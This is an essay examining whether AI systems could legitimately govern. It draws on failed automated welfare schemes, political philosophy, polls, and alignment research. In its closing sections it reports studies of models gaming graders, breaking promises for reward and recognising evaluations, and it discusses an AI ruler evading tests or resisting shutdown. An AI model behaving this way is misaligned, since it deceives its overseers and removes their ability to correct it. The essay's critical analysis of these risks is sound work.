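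In real courtrooms, the parties adapt to the judge, a difficulty that fixed case files leave out. *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*, in Scottish Legal News, reports research from Maynooth University and University College Dublin in which the quality of the legal argument could sway every major model tested. Good arguments should move a judge, but if an AI judge responds to polish as well as substance, the side with more money could rehearse its case against a copy of the judge thousands of times before the hearing, which is impossible with a human judge.

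### Shopkeepers, freelancers and referees

Deciding a case from a complete file is only a small part of governing. Governments also run things over months, with incomplete information, among people who want something from them. Anthropic tested a very modest version of this in Project Vend, where its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers.

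Claude lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, let staff talk it into discounts, and didn't take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15. In a second phase, which Anthropic described that December, newer models with better tools mostly made a profit. They were still easy to mislead, and one was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that American law has banned such contracts since 1958. When The Wall Street Journal let a version of the shopkeeper run a vending machine in its newsroom, reporters used forged company documents to persuade it to give everything away.

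Those were 2025 models, and AI has improved a great deal since. The Remote Labor Index, introduced in October 2025 by Mazeika and colleagues, gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animations, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. At that rate of improvement, today's failures are poor evidence about what AI will be able to do in two years. But in a freelance project the client has already decided what to ask for, and deciding that is often the hardest part of governing.

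A test called TASTE comes closer to the choices made at the top of an organisation. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other humans and 50 per cent for guessing. Newer models did no better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two recent models scored near chance and one scored below it. Models have improved much faster at mathematics, where a computer can check every line of a proof and a model can practise until it gets proofs right. Nobody can check as quickly whether a research programme or a pension reform was a good idea.

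Other tests of judgement favour the machines. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) found AI reviews of academic articles better than those of well-paid human experts "by every measure we could construct". In a Stanford study, sixteen law professors marked answers to contract law questions without knowing who had written them, and preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's three times out of four (Toohey, 2026, *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*). But *EuroExec* (2026) found that leading models did worse than experts on the kinds of decisions European executives make.

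These findings can all be true, because writing a thorough critique of one paper is a different skill from knowing which of two projects deserves the money. TASTE also counts agreement with experts as success, so a machine with better taste than the experts would get a bad score. A model with excellent taste should still agree with experts about the clear cases, so that probably isn't what happened here. But as AI improves, it will become harder to tell whether a machine judges worse or better than people.

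### Three states that let computers decide

Several governments have already let computers make decisions about people's money with little or no human checking, and three of them caused disasters.

**Robodebt** was an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly totals. The system divided the year's income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight. For example, a man might earn 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lose his job and claim benefits. His yearly income would be 26,000 dollars, so the system would count him as earning 1,000 a fortnight even while he was out of work. It would send him a debt notice, and he would have to find old payslips to prove it wrong.

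Officials had earlier treated a mismatch in the tax records as a reason to ask employers for the real figures. They handled about 20,000 cases a year, while the automated system reached 20,000 a week. The government unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The computer worked as designed. The welfare department's lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way was probably unlawful, but officials went ahead anyway. Ministers then defended the scheme for years as complaints increased. A current language model asked to review the plan would probably have spotted the flaw in the arithmetic, but the lawyers had already spotted it.

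**The Dutch childcare benefits scandal** involved something closer to AI, a self-learning model that the tax authority used from 2013 to score benefit claims for risk. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of possible fraud or error. Officials examined the high-scoring claims, but the system didn't show them why it had chosen a family. The authority read the law as all or nothing, so parents who had failed to document a small part of their costs could have to repay the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

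Here the model caused part of the harm by directing suspicion at foreigners, but people had chosen to let it use nationality. Officials demanded the ruinous repayments because of how they read the law, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until 2019. Investigators also pursued many families without using the model, for example by suspecting every client of one childminding agency.

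MiDAS, the system Michigan used from 2013 to detect unemployment fraud, had the least human supervision. It compared claims with employers' records and sent a questionnaire to people whose figures did not match, often to an online account they no longer used. If they did not answer within ten days, the system could rule that they had committed fraud. It then demanded the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, and the state seized wages and tax refunds to collect it. Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum in 2018 that 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings the computer made alone were wrong. When a human was involved, 44 per cent of 22,589 findings were wrong.

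Of the three, MiDAS is the strongest evidence against letting a machine decide alone, since adding people roughly halved the error rate. But it is poor evidence for human judgement, because people still wrongly accused thousands of claimants of fraud. The software's worst feature was its rule that claimants who didn't respond were guilty. A clerk could have applied that rule just as unjustly, but much more slowly, and someone might have noticed the problem after the first hundred cases.

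Defenders of AI government can fairly reply that none of these systems could understand a letter from a desperate parent, and that today's models can. This removes one cause of the failures, but all three governments could have bought better software and still chosen to put the burden of proof on the accused, ignore legal advice or value recovered money above accuracy.

### Hayek and the knowledge nobody holds

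The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason why even a brilliant central decision-maker might decide badly. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy depends on never exists in one place. Much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place." For example, a shipper knows of a half-empty boat, and a foreman knows which machine is about to fail. No office could collect all this before it went out of date.

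Prices let people use such knowledge without collecting it. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. The price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without needing to know why. A planner who wanted the same result would have to know which manufacturers could most easily do without tin, and the manufacturers themselves may not know that until the price rises.

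The obvious reply to Hayek is that his planners calculated by hand. The Polish economist Oskar Lange wrote in the 1960s that a computer could now solve the equations of a planned economy in less than a second. A superintelligence could also read every invoice and sensor as the data arrived, talk to each shipper and foreman every morning, and infer from people's behaviour what they had never told anyone. The further reading for Eagleman's episode includes a 2026 paper by Hou and colleagues on simulating the world with 8.3 billion artificial personas, roughly one for each person alive.

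This reply answers much of Hayek's argument. What the shipper knows about the boat is a fact, and cheap sensors and an AI that interviews people without tiring could collect many such facts. People would have a reason to lie if their answers determined what they received, but they also lie to human planners, and a superintelligence would presumably be harder to fool.

The argument is less successful against a point Hayek made later, in a 1968 lecture on competition as a "discovery procedure". Some knowledge does not exist until people choose and compete. A couple who have never had to choose between a larger flat and a shorter commute may have no settled preference for an AI to detect. They form one by looking at flats, arguing, and perhaps regretting their first choice. In 1990 nobody knew how much people would pay to carry a telephone everywhere, because people only found out by buying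 mobile phones. A very good simulation might predict such choices, but the only way to confirm the prediction would be to let people choose.

An economy also becomes harder to predict as the people in it get AI of their own. A government may understand the economy very well if it has a superintelligence and nobody else has AI. But once every company and household has one, the government's AI must predict the plans of machines about as intelligent as itself, which are also trying to predict what it will do.

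All of this counts much more against an AI that decides everything than against one that governs as most states do now, by setting taxes and enforcing contracts while leaving other economic decisions to markets. An AI ruler could accept Hayek's argument and still govern in this way.

### Goodhart's law

The other objection of principle is about what the machine would aim at. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns that had guided monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, after the government told English hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, some left patients waiting in ambulances outside so that the four hours would not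 start.

This can happen even if nobody cheats. Suppose an AI ranks thousands of possible policies by a measured score *M*, which is the policy's true value *V* plus an error *E*. The policy with the highest score will usually have both a high value and an error in its favor. If *V* and *E* are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, error accounts, on average, for half of the winner's apparent advantage over the average policy. If extreme errors are more common than extreme successes, that advantage may be almost all error, and searching through more policies, as a more powerful decision-maker does, makes the problem worse.

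Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI demonstrated this in 2022. They trained language models to score well with an automated grader, and used a second, larger grader to stand in for what people wanted. Both scores rose at first. With further training, the score the models were trained on kept rising, but the larger grader's score levelled off and then fell.

The bail study shows how a government might run into the same trouble. An algorithm designed only to minimise missed court dates would jail everybody, so Kleinberg's team had to hold the number of prisoners fixed. The missing consideration was obvious in that case, but a government pursues hundreds of aims at once, including some that nobody has written down because no official has ever disregarded them.

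An advocate of AI government can answer that these are the failings of a stupid optimiser. A superintelligence would understand that the four-hour target was meant to help patients. Gao and colleagues' results offer some support, since with larger graders the true score declined only after more training. Human officials also often game targets, so Goodhart's law is hardly a reason to prefer them. But a superintelligence could understand what people meant by a target without wanting to achieve it, just as the hospital managers understood the four-hour target and still left patients in ambulances.

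## Whether better decisions give a right to rule

Suppose someone builds an AI with none of these failings. It understands what targets are for, nobody can fool it, and it plans public spending better than any council ever has. In a referendum, a city votes 60 to 40 to let this AI set its budget permanently. Nobody can overturn the AI's budgets, and no later vote can take the power back. The buses start running on time and taxes hardly rise.

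The AI then taxes a baker who voted no, and it is closing the library on her street. She suspects that it is right about the library, but it is less obvious that she has a duty to pay the tax.

Her problem is *legitimacy*, the right to make binding decisions for others, as distinct from the ability to make good ones. In private life, people treat the two as separate. A neighbour who invests well has no right to manage anyone else's savings. Anyone who thinks that skill gives a right to govern has to explain why government is different.

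### Pilots and service providers

In the *Republic*, written around 375 BC, Plato compares democracy to a ship whose owner is strong but short-sighted and slightly deaf. The sailors quarrel over the helm, though none of them has studied navigation, and they dismiss the one real navigator as a stargazer. Plato concluded that philosophers should rule. On this view, the baker is like a passenger complaining about the ship's course, and the referendum added nothing because voting doesn't give anyone the knowledge needed to rule.

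The British philosopher Renford Bambrough objected in 1956 that a navigator knows how to reach a port, but the passengers choose which one. Plato's answer was that philosophers also know the right destination, because they have grasped what goodness is. Few people now believe that anyone has such knowledge, and drawing up good budgets would not prove that an AI had it.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz made a more modest case, known as the *service conception* of authority. In *Functional and Existential Authorities*, Cyr (2015) describes it as the centre of current debates about political authority. The difficulty, Raz writes in *The Problem of Authority*, is to explain what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another".

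Raz's answer starts from reasons people have before anyone gives them an order. The baker ought to pay a fair share towards roads and schools even if nobody sends her a bill. But she doesn't know what her share is, and if everybody guessed, the city would go broke. If paying the bill would bring her closer to doing what she ought than trusting her own estimate would, the bill binds her. He calls this the *normal justification thesis*. The bill then replaces her estimate, and she should not weigh it as one more opinion.

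He adds an independence condition. In some matters, it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Choosing a husband is an obvious example, even if a computer could pick a better one.

Raz's theory does not require a vote, so if it is correct, the AI could have had authority over the baker even after losing the referendum. Most residents would still have had to go along with its budgets, because a government that nobody follows cannot coordinate anyone. Since the theory requires no vote, Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that the normal justification thesis fails to capture what makes a democratic government legitimate. People care about how a government reached its decision and whether they had a part in it, as well as the result.

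The AI's claim is doubtful even on Raz's own terms, for two reasons. First, it may not meet the independence condition, because a city might reasonably think it should run its own affairs even if it would run them less well. Second, people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, a requirement that Placani examines critically in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Even if the AI's budgets served the baker better than her own judgement, she would still need good grounds for thinking so.

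Scott Alexander argues more bluntly, in his essay defending handover, that the state is a service provider and services may be automated. This seems right for much of a city's work, and the baker has no complaint if software schedules the bin lorries. But leaving the city is harder than leaving a phone company, because she would have to move house, and the city can seize her property if she doesn't pay. Governments usually appoint a regulator for private companies whose customers cannot leave, such as water companies, but the referendum left nobody with the power to regulate the AI.

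### Mill's good despot

The argument was already familiar in Victorian England, where it was a common saying that absolute monarchy would be the best government if a good despot could be guaranteed. John Stuart Mill called this "a radical and most pernicious misconception" in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He noted that such a despot would have to be all-seeing and well informed about every branch of the administration in every district. Advocates of machine rule think they can supply such a ruler. Mill was willing to suppose that such a despot could exist, but asked what would become of the people governed by a ruler of "superhuman mental activity".

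Mill thought they would become passive, because people who have no say in public affairs have no reason to think about them, and people lose abilities they don't use. When the baker argues for her library at a budget hearing, she has to listen to the cyclists and pensioners who want the same money, and find reasons that might persuade them. Under the AI, she only has to wait for the result. Mill concluded in the chapter *That the Ideally Best Form of Government is Representative Government* that everyone should ultimately have "a share in the sovereign power".

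An advocate of the AI can reply that few people get this education now. In many American cities, fewer than a third of eligible voters turn out to elect a mayor. Even in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, which from 1989 let neighbourhood assemblies decide much of its spending on public works, only tens of thousands of more than a million residents took part in the best years. Most people probably learn more about dealing with others at work, in their families and in clubs than from politics, and an AI that only set budgets would not interfere with any of those.

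Another of Mill's arguments, which does not depend on character, is that people's interests are safe only when they can stand up for them. A situation close to the baker's arose in Michigan, where the state sent emergency managers to take over the finances of struggling cities from their elected councils. Detroit's manager took the city through bankruptcy in less than two years. Flint, under another manager, began taking its water from the Flint River in April 2014 to save money. Residents soon complained about the smell and colour. Officials insisted for well over a year that the water was safe, even though it was drawing lead out of the pipes.

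An AI that made better decisions would not have poisoned Flint's water. But the people who drank the water noticed something was wrong before the experts admitted it, and the city politicians they could vote out had no power to act.

Mill weakened his case by accepting despotism over peoples whom he considered unready to govern themselves. He spent most of his career at the East India Company, which ruled much of India. A superintelligence might be further above everyone alive today than Mill imagined the British to be above Indians, so his reasoning could support its rule. Most readers now think he was wrong about India. If they are right, even a real gap in ability is not enough to settle who should rule.

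### Better by whose standard

The American political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by the specially qualified *guardianship*, and discussed it at length in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He pointed out that letting a surgeon operate is different from letting the surgeon decide whether the patient will have the operation. Guardians would need technical knowledge of what a policy will do, moral knowledge of which results are worth having, and the virtue to act on both. Even if the city's AI is superb at predicting the effects of a budget, it still has to decide how much longer people should wait for buses in exchange for a library.

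There may be no right answer for it to find. Suppose that the city has money for only one of three things, and that its residents fall into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Roads | Library | Tax cut |
| B | Library | Tax cut | Roads |
| C | Tax cut | Roads | Library |

Suppose two thirds of residents prefer roads to the library, two thirds prefer the library to a tax cut, and two thirds prefer a tax cut to roads. Whichever option the AI chooses, two thirds of residents would have preferred a particular alternative. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining such rankings can satisfy a short list of modest-looking fairness conditions. Greater intelligence doesn't solve this problem, because it remains even when everyone's rankings are known.

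An AI could add up the gains and losses if it knew how much each person cared. The library might mean everything to group B, for example, while the others had only mild preferences. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026), a blogger's interview with Claude about how it might govern, raises this possibility. Claude replied that the arithmetic would be easy but that there is no common unit, because two people who each rate their life at seven out of ten may not mean the same thing. It said more intelligence would help people reach a goal but would not settle which goal to choose.

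A council faces the same cycle, has no better unit, and may know less than the AI about what residents want. So Dahl's argument doesn't show that the council would choose more wisely. But it does mean that there is no expert to defer to on such questions, so it is hard to justify giving one party the whole decision when everyone's interests count equally.

The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing the right answer doesn't give someone a right to rule. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he writes in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He thinks a government needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. One of the baker's neighbours might suspect that the AI favours districts where residents fill in more surveys. His suspicion could be reasonable even if it were mistaken, and in that case, on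 Estlund's view, the AI's better decisions wouldn't give it a right to rule him.

Estlund does care about results. He notes that if fairness were all that mattered, a city could settle its budget by tossing a coin, which gives everyone's view an equal chance. He values democracy partly because he expects it to make better decisions than a coin toss would.

After thirty years of excellent budgets, the neighbour's suspicion might start to look as unreasonable as doubting that a calculator can add. Estlund himself supplies a second reply, in which a flight attendant, after a crash, orders an unhurt passenger to help with the injured. The passenger refuses, but Estlund thinks the order binds him anyway, because it would be wrong of him not to accept her authority. If the city were about to flood and only the AI could organise the evacuation, the baker might be in the same position. But the flight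 attendant's authority ends when the rescue does, and it is harder to argue that the baker does wrong by refusing to accept the authority of an AI that merely runs better buses.

### The kindly master

Suppose the AI is generous and reopens the baker's library as soon as it sees how much she minds. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would say she is still unfree. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines *domination* as being exposed to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not they ever use it. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all his life, but only because the master lets him, so he has good reason to keep the master happy.

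According to a report that Mowshowitz quotes, Elon Musk has predicted for years that people who live alongside superintelligence will be "like pet Labradors". A well-loved Labrador is a nearly perfect example of what Pettit objects to, which is living under a master's power, even when the master is kind.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that Pettit gives too much weight to the mere possibility of interference. If a master is almost certain never to interfere, they argue, the slave loses very little freedom, and most real slaves are so unfree because their masters do interfere. On this view, an AI that was practically certain to behave well would hardly threaten the baker. She would also have no need to flatter it if flattery had no effect on it. By contrast, a council majority that dislikes her street can hurt her every year.

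Pettit takes that last point seriously and doesn't think majority rule is enough. In his view, people escape domination by the state when they share control over it and can contest what it does, through courts and appeals as well as elections. On this account, an AI could draft every budget without dominating anyone if the city kept a court able to strike down a budget, a way for the baker to force a review of the library decision, and some means of dismissing the AI. The words "for good" in the referendum ruled out dismissing it.

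### Decisions that nobody can follow

Courts and appeals help only people who can say what is wrong with a decision. The philosopher John Danaher takes up this problem in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016), about government by algorithm. Borrowing the structure of Estlund's argument, he argues that public decisions need to be open to participation by the people they affect, that people cannot take part in decisions they cannot follow, and that algorithms increasingly make decisions in ways people cannot follow. He concludes that legitimacy suffers even as results improve.

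The baker might ask why the AI chose her library rather than the one across the river. The true answer could involve forecasts for 40,000 households and hundreds of services, none of which mattered much on its own. She could study it for a year and still be unable to respond to it.

Danaher considers two responses and doubts both. People could resist by keeping such systems out of important decisions, but they would give up the better results, which might include saved lives. Or they could accommodate the machines by improving human understanding or working alongside their own AI tools. But if the baker uses her own AI to check the city's, she has to accept its findings on trust.

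A defender of the AI can point out that hardly anyone follows a city's budget now. It runs to hundreds of pages, and the real reason for closing a library may be a private bargain between two councillors. An AI could explain every line to the baker as often as she liked, and show her what else the city would have to cut to keep the library open. That would be a great improvement, but an explanation simple enough for her to follow may leave out the actual reason for the decision.

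The political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra defends an AI technocracy against several of these objections in a 2020 article, which he describes in its title as "a shallow defence". He considers the objections that people need to take part in politics to flourish, that government without participation lacks legitimacy, that machines have no morality, and that machine government would be neither transparent nor accountable. He concludes that none of them defeats the proposal, provided that humans decide society's direction and fundamental goals and that mechanisms for control and backup exist. He even thinks participation could improve, presumably because voters could argue about what they want without having to master the technical details.

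In the baker's city, residents might vote on how much weight to give clean streets, safety and low taxes, and the AI would turn the weights into a budget. But people often learn what they want only by choosing, as Hayek argued about markets. Someone who votes for "more safety" may want street lights and be appalled to get cameras. The city could let residents see the draft budget and change the weights, several times if necessary, but they would then be making many of the decisions themselves, with very good advice from the AI.

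Sætra's conditions also exclude the AI the city voted for. They require a mechanism of control, and nobody can correct or replace this AI. His defence therefore covers a machine with much less power.

### Voting to stop voting

The obvious reply to nearly every objection so far is that the city chose to be governed by AI. A referendum would at least be more definite than the vague talk of "doing something democratic" that Mowshowitz says AI companies fall back on because they have no better plan.

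Consent would be a powerful justification if everyone gave it. Raz discusses whether it might create a special bond between a government and its people, which the service conception leaves out. But 40 per cent of the voters refused. A majority's decision normally binds the losers, who accept this partly because they can try again. The baker could accept a budget she hated because her side might win in four years. This vote bound her too, but it also took away her chance to win later.

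After thirty years, many of the people it binds will never have voted, because they moved to the city later or were children or not yet born at the time. Chicago's residents are in a milder version of this situation. In December 2008, the city council took only days to approve a 75-year lease of the city's parking meters for $1.15 billion. The city's inspector general later estimated that the meters had been worth almost a billion dollars more. Chicagoans born that year will be in their seventies when the lease ends, and until then the city has to compensate the company when it takes metered spaces out of use.

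An advocate may answer that constitutions also bind later generations, and that few people think them illegitimate for that. Germany's constitution even contains principles that no majority may amend. But those principles include democracy itself, so they prevent Germans from voting away their power to choose, which is the opposite of what the city did.

The European Central Bank is a better precedent for the AI. Its officials set interest rates for hundreds of millions of people who cannot overrule them, and ending the bank's independence would require every European Union member state to agree on a new treaty. People live with this arrangement, but the treaties give the bank one main aim, stable prices, whereas a city budget has dozens of competing aims. The bank's directors also serve only a single eight-year term.

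In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. We honour a person's choices out of respect for his freedom, and this choice would end that freedom. If the argument holds for one person, it is stronger for a city that votes to give up its freedom, because a 60 per cent majority would also be giving up the freedom of the other 40 per cent.

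Most of these objections concern the permanence of the handover rather than the use of a machine. If the city had handed over its budget for four years, with a new vote at the end, the baker could lose and try again, newcomers would get to vote, and Pettit's objection would be much weaker. Mill's worry about passive citizens would remain, and so would Danaher's worry.

### What people tell pollsters

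Some polls suggest that a referendum like the city's could pass. In January 2019, IE University in Spain asked more than 2,500 people in eight European countries whether they would rather have AI than politicians make important decisions about running their country, and a quarter leaned towards AI. In 2021 it asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that had access to their data. Among the Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour, and support in Spain was 66 per cent. In Britain 69 per cent were against, as were 60 per cent in the United States.

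The second question concerned only some of the seats, so humans would have kept the rest. It also involved getting rid of politicians, which is popular in its own right. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that regularly surveys about a thousand people across dozens of countries, found in 2025 that its respondents tended to trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. That may reflect how little they trusted the representatives.

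Americans answer very differently when asked about handing over control altogether. The firm Blue Rose Research asked a representative sample of slightly more than 2,000 adults about the AI companies' own hopeful visions, and *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reported the results on 28 November. Sixty-eight per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 per cent viewed a future run by AI negatively, and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. The last question apparently described a benevolent AI, since Koenfucius says six in ten respondents rejected a benevolent superintelligence that prevents harm.

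In the same poll, two thirds of people turned down the life of well-kept "pet dogs", blissful and free of material worries but with little role or control. Comparing people to dogs encourages them to refuse, so the figure for the benevolent superintelligence is probably the better guide. Teslo stresses that these people were rejecting what the companies describe as success, not a catastrophe.

How much this opposition matters depends on the theory of legitimacy. If legitimacy rests on consent, a majority against machine rule is close to decisive for now. On Raz's account, people may be wrong about what would serve them, and their opposition matters mainly because they might not comply. The answers also don't show what people would accept after living with a good AI administrator for ten years, because nobody has had that experience.

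Broader questions produce larger majorities. The Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), which draws on nationally representative surveys, found that 85 per cent of Americans want AI to be subservient to humans. An AI in charge of a budget could still be subservient, since civil servants are also supposed to serve the public while telling people what to pay. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) came closer to the baker's complaint. In its survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June, 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems.

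## Whether an AI ruler could be trusted and removed

People want an off switch because they cannot be sure what a very capable AI would do with power. Most defences of machine rule start from the assumption that the AI can be trusted. Parekh sums up the handoverist view as "A well-aligned AI decides, because it decides better." Alexander's condition is that people first satisfy themselves that the AI is aligned, but even this requires some way of checking whether it is.

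### Knowing whether an AI is aligned

In some respects an AI is easier to examine than a human candidate for office. Its developer can test it in thousands of simulated crises, read the reasoning it writes down before it acts, and inspect the activity inside its network while it decides. But most tests rely on observing what the AI does, and it may behave well for reasons that would no longer apply once it held power.

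Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied one such reason in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of these it has learned.

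The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty, while the other reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task in which they had to choose between finishing the job and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

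With a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the other copy. With a version from earlier in the same training run, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so further training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would earn a high score.

OpenAI had given these versions no safety training, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Breaking a promise in a programming exercise is also very different from seizing a country. The experiment therefore does not show that a future AI ruler would care only about its grader, but it does show that high marks cannot rule this out, because a model that cared only about its grader would get high marks too. Such a model would be a particularly risky ruler, since an AI with final authority has nobody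 above it to grade it. An elected AI would still have to please voters, but like some human presidents, it might find it easier to make the economy look good than to improve it.

Tests are also less informative if the AI recognises them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of the runs of one test before its release. The model may still behave the same way when it is not being tested, so this result alone does not show that it cheated.

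Anthropic's own audit of the same model found that, in 43 per cent of the transcripts, signals inside the network linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company did not report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

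Asking the AI about its values doesn't settle whether it can be trusted either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often did things that, when asked directly, it said would harm real people.

A clean record is stronger evidence that an AI is well aligned if a badly aligned AI would probably have misbehaved. If half of all candidates for ruler are badly aligned and a year's trial exposes nine in ten of those, an AI that passes is 91 per cent likely to be well aligned. But if most badly aligned AIs recognise the trial and behave well, so that it exposes only one in ten, passing raises the likelihood from 50 per cent to 53 per cent.

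Researchers may find better tests. Højmark and colleagues' method already avoids some of the trouble by changing the model's beliefs through training instead of stating them in the test, although models sometimes still recognised the set-up as a test. For now, AISI concludes that "Alignment is not solved", and that tracking what AI systems do in use is therefore even more important. An earlier AISI summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, describes three kinds of oversight: auditing a system before release, monitoring it during use, and investigating after something goes wrong. An AI ruler could stop all three unless somebody kept the power to overrule it.

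### What the power to remove it is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much that power matters. Suppose human government is worth 50 points a year to the people living under it, and they are planning for 100 years. Rule by an aligned AI is worth 80 points a year, and rule by a misaligned one is worth nothing.

Staying with human government gives 50 × 100 = 5,000 points. An irrevocable handover gives 8,000 points if the AI is aligned and 0 if it is not. If *p* is the chance that the AI is aligned, the handover is worth 8,000*p* on average, which beats 5,000 only when *p* is above 62.5 per cent.

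Now let people remove a bad ruler after one year with probability *q*. If they succeed, they lose the first year and then have 99 years of human government, worth 4,950 points. The handover pays when

8,000*p* + 4,950*q*(1 − *p*) > 5,000.

With *q* at 0.9, *p* only has to exceed about 15 per cent.

| Chance of removing a bad ruler after a year | Chance of alignment needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% |
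| 0.5 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 15% |
| 0.99 | 3% |

People who are confident that they can remove an AI ruler can reasonably try one that they think is probably bad, but otherwise they need to be fairly sure that it is good.

The result depends on some generous assumptions. A cruel ruler could score below zero, and at minus 50 points a year, an irrevocable handover would require a 77 per cent chance of alignment. People might also have forgotten how to govern by the time they took power back. If human government after a removal were worth only 25 points a year, the 15 per cent threshold would rise to 48 per cent, even if the off switch worked as well as before.

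Critics object most to setting *q* at 0.9. An AI able to govern the world would control its armies and power stations, and would probably supply most of the information people used to judge it. It might foresee and prevent an attempt to remove it. If it could always do so, *q* would be zero and the threshold would return to 62.5 per cent.

People would not learn much from testing the off switch about whether it would work when they needed it. An aligned AI would let people turn it off, and a misaligned one might also comply with a drill if it could tell that they meant to turn it on again afterwards.

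One way to keep *q* high is to use AIs to monitor other AIs. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI who wants humans to stay in control, suggests doing this and keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones, so that no misaligned system becomes strong enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent for its type, but points out that the proposal would require a cap on the speed of AI progress, which Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce. The monitoring AIs would also need to be trustworthy, which raises the problem of testing again.

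The 0.9 is more believable when the AI's domain is smaller. If an AI that set one city's budget misbehaved, the national government could cut off its electricity and have accountants take over. Under a singleton, there would be no outside authority to step in. The arithmetic therefore supports limited, reversible handovers, but gives very little support to the complete handover that Alexander calls "God".

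### Soon or later

Some people want to put a benevolent AI in charge soon, while those who control AI still mean well. They fear that greedy or cruel people will eventually capture the technology and train it to serve them.

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that an AI that seized power might still have good values. Its training to accept human correction must have failed, but its training in good values might have worked, because these are partly separate problems. A takeover would therefore be only a moderate sign that the AI's values were bad, which Forethought presents as a reason to worry somewhat less about an AI takeover. Someone who expects a human dictator to be selfish might even prefer the AI. But people could not remove a ruler that does not accept correction, so the outcome would depend entirely on its values.

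The case for speed also depends on who would hand over power. Only the few people who control the most advanced models could do it soon. If they are selfish, they will choose an AI that suits them. Otherwise, the danger of capture is less immediate, although their successors or a government could still take the technology from them. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin distrusts plans that start from "we are the good guys", and that distrust applies here too.

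Waiting before irrevocably handing power to an AI has two advantages. Researchers can learn more about whether the AI is aligned, and people can still choose to hand over power later.

The earlier illustration can show how much the evidence is worth. Suppose the AI has a 70 per cent chance of being aligned. An irrevocable handover today is then worth 5,600 points on average, which is better than never handing over. But if ten years of research would reveal for certain whether the AI is aligned, waiting would be worth 6,890 points on average: 500 for the decade, plus 90 years at 80 points a year if the AI proved good or 50 if it proved bad.

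Waiting would still be better than handing over power at once if the chance of a dictator capturing AI by the end of the decade and making the remaining years worthless were below about 20 per cent. But if people learned nothing about the AI in those ten years, waiting would be slightly worse, even with no risk of a dictator.

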